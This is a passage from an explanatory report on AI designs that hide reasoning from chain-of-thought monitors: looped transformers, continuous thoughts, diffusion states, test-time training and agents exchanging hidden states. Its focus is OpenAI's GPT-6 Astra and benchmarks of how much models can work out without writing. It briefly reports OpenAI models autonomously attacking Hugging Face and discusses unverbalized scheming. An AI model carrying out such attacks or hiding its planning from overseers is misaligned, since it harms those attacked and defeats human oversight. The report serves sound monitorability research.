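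Two other diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, pass only the draft from one round to the next, as ordinary tokens and blanks still to be filled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if people can read the drafts, the opaque serial depth of the whole process is that of a single pass. Redwood's rule gives the same result, but Redwood suspects that the drafts will be harder to follow than a chain of thought because the reasoning happens all over the text at once. For anyone who shares this worry, it suggests a stricter rule that counts an output as readable only if each pass produces few tokens.

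DiffusionGemma also passes on a continuous state for each position. As in soft thinking, this state is a mixture of word embeddings weighted by the model's predictions. A small network transforms the mixture, and the model adds the result to the draft in the next round. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 60% at some position and "dark" 40%, and the prediction is too uncertain to keep either word. The draft might then contain a random word such as "seven" at that position, but the mixture of "red" and "dark" still reaches the next round.

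These mixtures can carry a hidden chain of computation through every round, so DiffusionGemma's depth depends heavily on whether people can read the mixtures. The bound of 608,016 assumes that people can't and that the model uses all 48 rounds. Engels and colleagues note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model normally stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so its usual depth may be about a third of the bound. The chain also ends with each block, because the next block starts without any mixtures and receives the earlier blocks only as finished text. A longer answer therefore adds almost no depth, whereas each additional continuous thought adds a whole pass.

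### Stored states, changing weights and messages between agents

Some AI models keep notes from one conversation to the next, and so far these notes are text. The opaque persistent memory described earlier would instead store hidden states and feed them back into the first layer, so a hidden chain could run through many sessions. Saving and reloading the KV cache wouldn't by itself have this effect, because each layer would get back only its own entries.

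Redwood Research considers such memories concerning, but somewhat less so than continuous thoughts, because the loop is slower. It mentions a possible exception for loops that run only once a day or once a week.

Test-time training stores information in a model's weights, which normally don't change while people use the model. The model continues to train on the text it is reading by predicting the next token, measuring its error and adjusting its weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses this method to handle long texts. The time per token stays constant however long the text is, and at 128,000 tokens the model is 2.7 times faster than one with full attention.

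An error measured at the last layer can change the weights of earlier layers, so weight updates can carry information back down through the model without text. If a model updated its weights 100 times while working on a problem, a hidden chain of computation could in principle run through 100 passes. Whether a model would learn to use this route depends on its training. In the simplest version, the updates only improve next-token prediction, and nothing trains the model to store useful information for later passes. Redwood would accept a definition that exempted this version.

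It treats methods like the one in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* as a greater concern. In these methods, an earlier stage of training chooses starting weights that make the later updates as useful as possible, which directly rewards the model for storing information in its weights that will help it later. Ordinary retraining between uses doesn't count towards depth, because it isn't part of the model's work on a problem.

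Models could also pass hidden states to each other. If agents in a team did this instead of sending text, the hidden chain would continue from one agent to the next. An agent about to shut down could also hand its state to a successor. Redwood expects that building a capable model with deep recurrence would take a lot of research, but that connecting several such models through hidden states might then be easy. It recommends that developers avoid these connections even if they adopt recurrent models.

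Translating a model's hidden states into text wouldn't necessarily make its reasoning readable. Redwood describes a system in which one network turns the model's last hidden state into a long passage of text, and another turns the passage back into a hidden state for the next pass. If the passage preserves nearly everything, the system works just like one that passes on the hidden states directly. Training would also reward accurate encoding of those states, so the words in the passage could lose their usual meaning.

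The table compares these designs. "Largest known use" refers to the examples discussed here.

| Design | What passes unread | Effect on opaque serial depth | Largest known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | Hidden states at extra positions | Almost none | Research model, 1 billion parameters |
| Filler tokens | Hidden states at extra positions | Almost none | Tests on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 |
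| Folded written steps | Steps the model no longer writes | None | Mistral 7B |
| Mamba and DeltaNet layers | A running state of fixed size | Moderate increase | Kimi-K3, 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Diffusion that passes only tokens | Nothing between rounds | Almost none, if people can read the drafts | LLaDA and Dream |
| Diffusion with continuous states | Mixtures of word embeddings | Up to 48 passes per block | DiffusionGemma, 25.2 billion parameters |
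| Memories stored as activations | Hidden states from earlier sessions | Grows with each session that builds on the last | Possible future design |
| Test-time training | Changes to the weights | Grows with the number of updates | Research models reading 128,000 tokens |
| Agents exchanging hidden states | Hidden states sent as messages | Grows with the longest chain of messages | Possible future design |

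## How far have frontier developers adopted these designs?

The main evidence that a leading commercial model uses one of these designs concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It consists of one news report, an indirect reply from OpenAI's chief scientist and a few sentences in the company's documents.

### The report and the reply

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI published Astra's safety documents. It relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, who said that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, and therefore reveals less of its thinking. The article traced the technique to the paper by Geiping and colleagues on Huginn. It also said that the loss of visibility was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself and that OpenAI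 was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable, but much of the alarmed reaction ignored both points.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He objected to "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model in 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same post.

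Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm the loops, but Kahn is paraphrasing, and the article's direct quotes from Pachocki are about OpenAI's commitment to monitoring and don't mention loops. The safer reading is that the loops have been reported and not denied, while the limit on depth comes from OpenAI itself.

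### What a factor of two allows

Pachocki's figure limits Astra's total depth relative to GPT-4's but leaves the number of loops open. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has. If it had 100, Astra could run up to 200 layers per token. That might mean 200 different layers with no loops, 100 layers run twice, or 50 run four times. Astra could also have 60 layers, with a block of 20 run eight times and the other 40 run once.

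The limit is reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that depth normally grows by about 22% a year, which would roughly double it over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. If Pachocki is right, Astra is no deeper than expected at that rate, although the growth estimate is extrapolated from open models.

OpenAI has not disclosed how Pachocki measured depth. If Astra's loops share a KV cache, counting the layers run per token could understate the longest hidden chain, because some forms of sharing let hidden results pass from token to token. That chain could be much longer than a single pass. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether Astra was trained with more loops than it now runs. If so, OpenAI could deepen the model by changing a setting. Otherwise, the experiments with smaller looped models suggest that extra loops would improve performance little without further training.

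The statement also covers only the models OpenAI had at the time. It doesn't extend to later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What OpenAI's documents add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document published on 3 September 2026, describes the model's training data and reinforcement learning, but its training section gives no information about layers or loops. The card mentions architecture in a passage on controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. Astra does this far better than its predecessor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the change is not "differentially due to any architectural changes", but the sentence doesn't identify any.

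It also makes a narrower claim than some coverage suggested. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* applied it to the whole decline in how well overseers can monitor Astra. The broader claim comes from Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. He wrote on X that the decline came from greater intelligence, not "architecture changes". Gizmodo says that phrase almost certainly refers to recurrent depth.

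Loops add computation between tokens, so they should mainly improve what a model can do without writing anything, rather than its controllability. OpenAI reports a large increase in what its models can do without writing, and the sentence about architecture doesn't directly cover that increase. But OpenAI adds that this ability and controllability have risen together.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) gives three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them much more capable without any written reasoning. Recurrence is not one of these reasons, and the essay does not discuss Astra's architecture, although Kahn had reported that Pachocki would share more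 about it. Looping could contribute to the third effect, but Pachocki's earlier post attributed the trend to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the system card, also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it doesn't mention looping.

Looped models can write out their working, as Huginn and Ouro both do. Astra also writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read, and the system card reproduces samples of it. Kahn is therefore wrong to explain looped transformers as models whose only readable output is the final answer.

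### The dispute over the precedent

Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Both were reacting to the first report, before Pachocki had given any figure for depth.

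According to the article, Greenblatt expected Astra's hidden depth to be limited and the model still to need its chain of thought, though less than before. He mainly feared that OpenAI or others would keep expanding the hidden part until it contained nearly all of the reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, made the same point about loops, saying that OpenAI could increase the recurrence massively if it pushed the technique further. Several of the experts Kahn describes were also less worried about Astra than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend.

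A developer can't simply increase a finished model's depth without limit, but can retrain it with loops instead of building a deeper model from scratch, as You et al. did with a Qwen model. This makes a large increase in depth easier to reach than with ordinary layers, though nobody has publicly shown that many loops are worth the extra compute in a frontier model.

Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, raised a problem that remains even if OpenAI never adds a loop. He argued that once a model's depth depends on its recurrence, people outside the company have a harder time knowing whether it is being safe. The number of loops can change between releases, and users might not be able to tell.

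OpenAI researchers denied that the company had moved to latent reasoning. Korbak wrote that no frontier developer had yet trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale, and that the day one does could be one of the darkest of the current era. Taken literally, his statement would rule out any recurrence in Astra. But he may have meant only recurrence deep enough to prevent monitoring, or the kind that carries hidden states from one token to the next. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said it would be "incredibly stupid" if a false belief that OpenAI was using neuralese set off a race to the bottom.

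Both have an interest in defending their employer, but they also volunteered that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, and Korbak said he was deeply worried by the trend. They disagree with the critics more about this model's architecture than about the value of readable reasoning. Pachocki and Shlegeris both co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and others. As TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out, they asked developers in that paper to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

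Some outside researchers thought from the start that the alarm was excessive. Xuan, a researcher posting on X, compared looping to stacking more layers, except that the number of layers can vary. Xuan noted that looped models had been known for years and still write a chain of thought. A model that ran the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before producing a single token would change Xuan's assessment, but Xuan thought this unlikely because such models are hard to train. The figure Pachocki later gave for Astra was far lower.

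In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. He says looping isn't the reason Astra writes less, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a translation of his article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less.

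The comparison with layers is sound for Astra as it is now. A 32-layer model that runs twice has about the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to monitor. If anything, it should be less flexible, since both runs use the same weights. But the comparison doesn't address the models that come after Astra, which were the concern of the people most worried about the precedent.

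Several critics revised their view after Pachocki replied. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the report very bad if true, because he had expected chains of thought to supply much of the evidence that a model was misaligned. He then called Pachocki's figure "great news" and said the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor, but urged companies to go no further until they have much better tools for alignment and interpretability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the same organisation and used to work on governance at OpenAI, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom on monitorability, in which others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Greenblatt's concern about future models doesn't depend on Astra's exact depth, and Hashim reports that the reply did not fully calm such fears.

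### Other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not said publicly whether their leading closed models use loops or continuous thoughts. Companies rarely describe the architecture of closed models, so their silence isn't evidence either way. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 paper as individual authors, and it doesn't commit their employers to an architecture.

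Several large AI companies have publicly experimented with these designs. Coconut came from Meta, and most of the researchers behind the full-bandwidth transformer work at Microsoft. Google has released DiffusionGemma, and its researchers worked on Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design that chooses the number of loops for each token. ByteDance helped build Ouro. All of these models are small compared with the companies' main products. Companies never adopt many of the ideas they publish, so this research doesn't show that any product uses the same methods. They may also have adopted methods they haven't published.

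The record is clearer for Chinese developers that release their weights, because anyone can inspect the models. Raschka's survey of looped models includes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 open-weight model with about three billion parameters. Moonshot's much larger Kimi-K3 keeps a running state in most layers. None of the open-weight reasoning models that Sheffield and colleagues surveyed was deep enough for thousands of continuous thoughts in a row. So as of September 2026, the strongest open-weight models still had to do their long reasoning in tokens.

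Open-weight models provide only limited reassurance about the closed models, which are some months ahead. They show that developers can build very capable models without deep recurrence, but we can't tell from them what the leading companies have found worthwhile since.

### What developers gain and lose

The usual commercial argument for looping is that it gets more performance from a smaller model. Kahn writes that studies have found looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Ouro's results support roughly similar savings in parameters, but not in computation.

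Saving parameters can still be worth a lot, because every running copy of a model has to keep its weights in the memory of expensive chips. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 5.6 terabytes for its weights alone. If looping let a developer store half as many parameters, each copy would need 2.8 terabytes less, before counting any extra cache for the loops. Looping can also improve performance a lot, as the second loop does in LoopCoder-v2.

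Loops could also reduce how much a model has to write. If that lowered the total cost, it would appeal to the many business customers who Kahn reports are complaining about the price of the most advanced models. But a developer that charges by the token could earn less for the same work if reasoning got shorter, unless prices changed.

Kahn mentions that latent reasoning might also protect against distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models' chains of thought this way, and reasoning that never appears in text is harder to copy. But a developer can get much of this protection by hiding the text from users. The developer can still read the hidden text, whereas latent reasoning is hard for anyone to read. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains of thought since its first reasoning model,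 o1-preview. Pachocki says the main reason was to avoid having to train the reasoning to look acceptable, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

Despite these gains, the designs have the technical drawbacks already described: they need more computation for the same quality, longer delays before each token, larger caches, and reinforcement learning that doesn't fit existing software. Continuous thoughts are even harder to train. Developers therefore have reasons to prefer a few loops to a design that reasons entirely in hidden states, at least until methods improve.

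Losing monitorability would also hurt the developer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that OpenAI and outside evaluators relied on chains of thought to reconstruct what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Without that text, OpenAI would have had much more trouble working out why its models did this and what to fix. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, which it says takes significant compute. This monitoring would be less useful if the monitors couldn't read the model's reasoning. Pachocki expects that progress in AI will increasingly be limited by how much confidence developers have in their monitoring, and Carroll expects this to limit responsible developers quite soon.

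However, a developer that makes its model cheaper or more capable benefits as soon as it sells the model, while the harm from weaker monitoring may appear only after an incident, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. If one company adopts deep recurrence and gains an advantage, the others also have more reason to follow, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. This is why Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to work towards an industry-wide standard rather than rely on OpenAI's restraint alone. Carroll agrees that shared limits would be in everyone's interest.

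### The forecast in *AI 2027*

Part of the reaction in September came from a comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, automated researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, make several algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027. One of these adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to the model's written scratchpad, which lets it think for longer without writing its thoughts down. When *The Information* published its report, Larsen said that reality was moving faster than the scenario.

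*AI 2027* describes a bigger change than the one reported in Astra. The model in the scenario feeds information from late layers back to early ones as it works through a problem, much as continuous thoughts do, and has a memory that isn't text, so its hidden chain of reasoning can grow with the length of the task. In an ordinary looped transformer, the chain ends when the model produces the next token, and Pachocki says OpenAI has kept it short. On the public evidence, the change that the scenario dates to March 2027 has not happened early.

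AI 2027 suggested that companies had held back from neuralese mainly because it prevents models from processing a whole text at once during training. It predicted that better techniques would reduce this problem by about April 2027. Looping avoids most of the problem, which may explain why a modest form of recurrence would reach a frontier model first. For the same reason, the reported design is weak evidence about when neuralese will arrive.

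## How much can frontier models work out without writing?

People outside OpenAI can't inspect Astra's layers, but they can test how much it gets right without writing out its reasoning. The usual measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without a chain of thought. A model with a three-minute horizon can immediately answer about half of the problems that take people three minutes.

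### Estimating the horizon

Gould, Ward and colleagues published estimates for a range of models in *Think Fast* (June 2026). They collected 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions, along with estimates of how long the questions take a person. In most benchmarks the answer is a single token, so the model has to do all its work in one forward pass. The others ask for longer answers, such as a computer program. The main estimate uses only the single-token benchmarks, where a model can't use the beginning of its answer as notes for the rest.

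The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of solving it is

chance = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *h* is the horizon and *s* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of three minutes and an *s* of 0.5, the chance is two thirds for a 45-second task, one half for a three-minute task and one third for a twelve-minute task.

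GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, has a horizon of about three minutes, with a wide 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Gould and colleagues found that the horizon has doubled about once a year, and estimated that a model with 1.3 times as many layers has twice the horizon.

A time horizon in minutes can't be converted into a number of serial steps. Most people would need many minutes to multiply two nine-digit numbers, but Deng and colleagues' 12-layer model could do it without writing out the steps, because most of the calculation can happen in parallel. A person also spends part of the time reading the question and remembering facts, which a model does almost instantly.

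Testers also have to make sure the model writes no reasoning. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, OpenAI can run Astra with its reasoning switched off but doesn't offer this mode to the public. Outside testers have instead used instructions that discourage reasoning, then checked that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens.

### Astra on the same tests

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was among the first to warn about this ability. According to TNW, he wrote on X that Astra seemed able to do hard competition maths without writing out its working. A follow-up to *Think Fast* then ran the model on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, and Astra's horizon on each benchmark separately.

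| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 1 | 55 | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| Tower of London (planning puzzles) | 37 | 70 | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. It is 15 seconds for KenKen and 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage in another AI agent's actions. Only 16 benchmarks gave a usable horizon of their own, and their median is two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon.

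That median leaves out the tasks Astra does best on. It scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. When a model gets nearly everything right, the results show only that its horizon is longer than the benchmark's tasks. One of the ten tests whether a model can follow a chain of lookups, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links. That doesn't contradict Subramani's finding of four to five links. If the prompt contains the whole table, as the name "N-hop lookup" suggests, a model can use the doubling method to cover ten links in about four rounds.

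With all the single-token benchmarks included, the fitted curve puts Astra's horizon at 150 minutes. But the curve is so flat (*s* is about 0.28) that this number means little. The same curve gives Astra an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person one minute and a 33% chance on one that takes a person 32 hours. Few people would believe the 33% figure for a model that answers with a single token.

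### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

To make up for the missing long tasks, the follow-up added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon from 150 minutes to about 19. The researchers concluded that the true value is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

They justified the zeros by pointing out that Astra does badly on several real benchmarks with much shorter tasks, such as sudoku and KenKen, so it would presumably fail at much longer puzzles of the same type. They also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks. The next table gives the results when the shortest imaginary tasks take two hours. Its estimates are medians over many random resamplings of the data, so they differ from the single best fits of 150 and 19 minutes.

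| Imaginary benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

One reader objected that the zeros have no basis in the data and are quite different from what the fitted curve predicts. Given Astra's results on the longest real tasks, the reader would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on new tasks of two to four hours. The reader argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall with task length as the curve assumes, and that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative either when a model gets so many tasks right, and agreed that the real solution is a set of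 longer tasks.

The table supports this objection. The lower end of the interval stays between about 6 and 13 minutes for every number and length of imaginary benchmarks that the researchers tried, while the upper end depends almost entirely on how many zeros they add. Even the lower end depends on including the benchmarks that Astra has mastered, although the horizon is still 9.2 minutes without them. The 80% horizon also hardly changes, from about 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks to 1.5 minutes with them, so Astra still fails about one in five quite short tasks.

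The interval for GPT-5.5 contains the whole range proposed for Astra, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of a jump between the two models. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence, because both models answered the same kinds of questions and Astra's lead is often more than 30 points.

### The AI Security Institute's estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Astra before its release and estimated its no-CoT horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, AISI had little time for the work, and the estimate may be too high because of contamination. This means that some of the test problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, which could have let it recall answers instead of working them out.

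AISI returned to the subject on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by which time its figure for Astra had risen. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier reached about 6 minutes. In AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

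The AISI figures fit the 24 minutes that the *Think Fast* follow-up found for competition maths. But maths is one of Astra's best subjects, so neither result is strong evidence of its horizon on other tasks. Contamination could also have affected both results, since competition problems and their solutions circulate widely online.

### Serial calculation without notes

LatentMathBench avoids contamination by generating its problems at random, and it comes closer to measuring serial steps. Each problem gives starting values for some variables and then changes them line by line. One problem starts with *a* = 8, *b* = 9, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, and its first four lines work out as follows:

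- *b* becomes *b* − *d*, which is 6.
- *d* becomes *a* + 1, which is 9.
- *b* becomes *b* − *c*, which is 4.
- *c* becomes *d* − *b*, which is 5.

The third line depends on the result of the first, and the fourth depends on the results of the second and third, so these four lines contain a chain of three steps. The full problem has twenty lines, and the model must answer with only the final value of one variable. A short reminder after each line encourages the model to work out the new value while it reads.

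The horizon here is the problem length at which a model is right half the time. Astra's was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times that of GPT-4. By these figures, Sol's horizon was less than twice GPT-4's, so OpenAI's models had improved slowly for three years before Astra quadrupled the horizon in one generation. If the *Think Fast* horizon doubled every year over the same period, most of that growth must have come from something other than longer serial calculation.

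Astra took some shortcuts. On long problems with only one variable, it could often predict the final value without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some results much more often than others. For example, dividing one small whole number by another and dropping the remainder often gives 0 or 1, whatever the earlier steps were. Two harder versions of the benchmark therefore leave these operations out. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and the binary operation XOR. All models did worse on these versions, but Astra still beat the others by a factor of about three.

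This result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If each step took the same number of layers in both models, doubling the depth would only double the number of steps. Astra must therefore either do more per layer, which better training could explain, or have a longer hidden chain than its layer count suggests. The second could happen if its loops share a cache in a way that passes hidden results from token to token. LatentMathBench can't distinguish between these two explanations.

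### What filler adds

Filler tokens also help Astra. The *Think Fast* follow-up appended the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to each question, up to a chosen length, and Astra still had to answer immediately afterwards. On competition maths its accuracy rose as follows:

| Filler tokens | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | |
| 10 | 79.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 86.6 | 9.5 |
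| 500 | 89.5 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 88.7 | 11.6 |

The gain stops growing somewhere after 100 tokens, and the difference between 500 and 1,000 is within the margin of error. Filler helped less on other tests. With 500 filler tokens, Astra gained 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and short filler lowered its score on one test of strategic reasoning.

A standard horizon test without filler therefore underestimates how well Astra can do mathematics when it doesn't write out its reasoning. In practice, a long prompt or the model's own text can often serve as filler.

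In an ordinary transformer, filler adds only parallel computation, so the gain suggests that Astra had too little parallel computation for many of these problems. But if Astra's loops pass hidden results from token to token, filler could also lengthen the serial chain. Competition maths requires both parallel and serial work, so this experiment doesn't show which improved. A purely serial task, like the harder versions of LatentMathBench, would be a better test, because filler should help an ordinary transformer very little there.

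### Better text prediction

OpenAI researchers said in September that Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is only part of the explanation. Based on Astra's general abilities, it estimates a mathematics horizon of five to nine minutes, well short of AISI's figure of 30. It calls the remaining gap "dark matter" and suggests several possible sources, including looping, changes in training, and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. This estimate is an informal extrapolation, though, and contamination could account for some of the gap.

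OpenAI published a more systematic study on 10 November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and 14 co-authors examined how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect both what a model can do without a chain of thought and how controllable its written reasoning is.

They found that no-CoT ability improves when the base model has lower perplexity, and with some architectural changes. A base model has finished pre-training but had no further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in text it wasn't trained on. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

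A plausible reason for the link is that pre-training rewards a model for predicting each token in one forward pass, and people often write down results without the steps that led to them. To predict the answer in a textbook that omits the working, a model has to do some of the working in its hidden states. Learning to predict text better would then partly mean learning to reason better without writing.

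The study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. According to the system card, Astra followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought 60.9% of the time when the chain was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, one of the co-authors, had reported in September that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models.

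A developer might therefore be able to reduce controllability by changing how it does reinforcement learning. No-CoT ability is harder to limit, because it seems to improve as models get better at prediction, which also makes them more useful in general. Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. *astra is hard to monitor* had called this the worst case, because a decline caused by a particular training mistake would be easier to reverse.

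On 5 December, draganover (2026) reported further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, finding a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT ability of the finished models built from them. In the post, draganover asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT horizon for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

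If the correlation holds, part of Astra's jump could come from a base model that predicts text better. But the correlation doesn't show that perplexity is the only cause, because newer models also tend to be deeper and to have had more training of other kinds. draganover agrees that architectural changes, such as Astra's reported loops, can raise no-CoT ability further.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) gives more detailed figures from the post, but it is a weak source because it is a satirical summary written by an AI. It reports that OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which pulls the line towards Astra's own result. When draganover fitted the trend to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If these figures are accurate, Astra can do considerably more without writing than expected from its perplexity.

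### How much could looping explain?

*Think Fast* estimates that the horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. Doubling the layers amounts to about 2.6 such increases (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2), so the horizon would double about 2.6 times, making it roughly six times as long. Three minutes for GPT-5.5 would become about 19 minutes for Astra, almost exactly the follow-up's estimate. AISI's rise from 6 to 40 minutes is also close to sixfold.

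The close match is partly luck, and the calculation probably overstates the effect of depth. Developers of closed models don't publish layer counts, so the estimate relies on models whose design is public. The deeper ones usually also have more parameters and more training, which must account for some of their longer horizons. Sheffield and colleagues think depth normally grows 22% a year. If the estimate measured the effect of depth alone, that growth would account for about three quarters of the yearly doubling, leaving surprisingly little for bigger models and better data to explain.

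Pachocki said that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI has not said that it is twice as deep as GPT-5.5, and Pachocki has not published the depth of the models in between. If GPT-5.5 was already 1.5 times as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be at most a third deeper than GPT-5.5. The same rule would then predict a horizon only about twice as long, or six minutes.

On the other hand, a loop may help more with serial calculation than an equal number of separate layers, as it did on nested arithmetic in Zhu and colleagues' small models. That task resembles LatentMathBench, where Astra's lead is hardest to explain by depth alone. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent advantage for loops on maths word problems.

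Astra's gains on other benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement came from something other than loops. Its score on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, rose from 64% to 89%, and loops don't help a model store more knowledge. On sudoku, which can require long chains of deduction, it improved by only six points. Raschka attributes most of Astra's general performance to better training methods and data, though he thinks it very likely that the model uses loops.

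Korbak said in September that architecture changes had not caused the loss of monitorability. Looping could still have improved no-CoT ability, and the November study he co-wrote found that some architecture changes do improve it. It is plausible that looping contributed to Astra's lead in serial calculation, but much less plausible that it contributed to Astra's broader gains. A model without loops would probably also have done better than GPT-5.5 without writing if OpenAI had trained it with the same data and methods as Astra.

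## Would these designs make long unverbalized planning possible?

Some of these designs could, although nobody has publicly shown a model making a long plan in its hidden states. Running a model's layers two or three times adds only a little room for unseen planning, but a model that took a thousand continuous thoughts in a row would not need to write its plans down.

The argument that scheming would show up in text had five premises, and these designs directly affect two of them. One is that a single forward pass has too few steps for long planning. The other is that results from the late layers return to the early layers only as text. Whether the text reveals the plan depends mostly on training.

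### From two loops to a thousand thoughts

The 60-layer example model had an NLS depth of 5,160. The table shows what its depth would be if a developer looped the whole stack or had the model feed its hidden states back as continuous thoughts.

| Design | Layers in sequence | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60 | 5,160 |
| Two loops | 120 | 10,320 |
| 32 loops | 1,920 | 165,120 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

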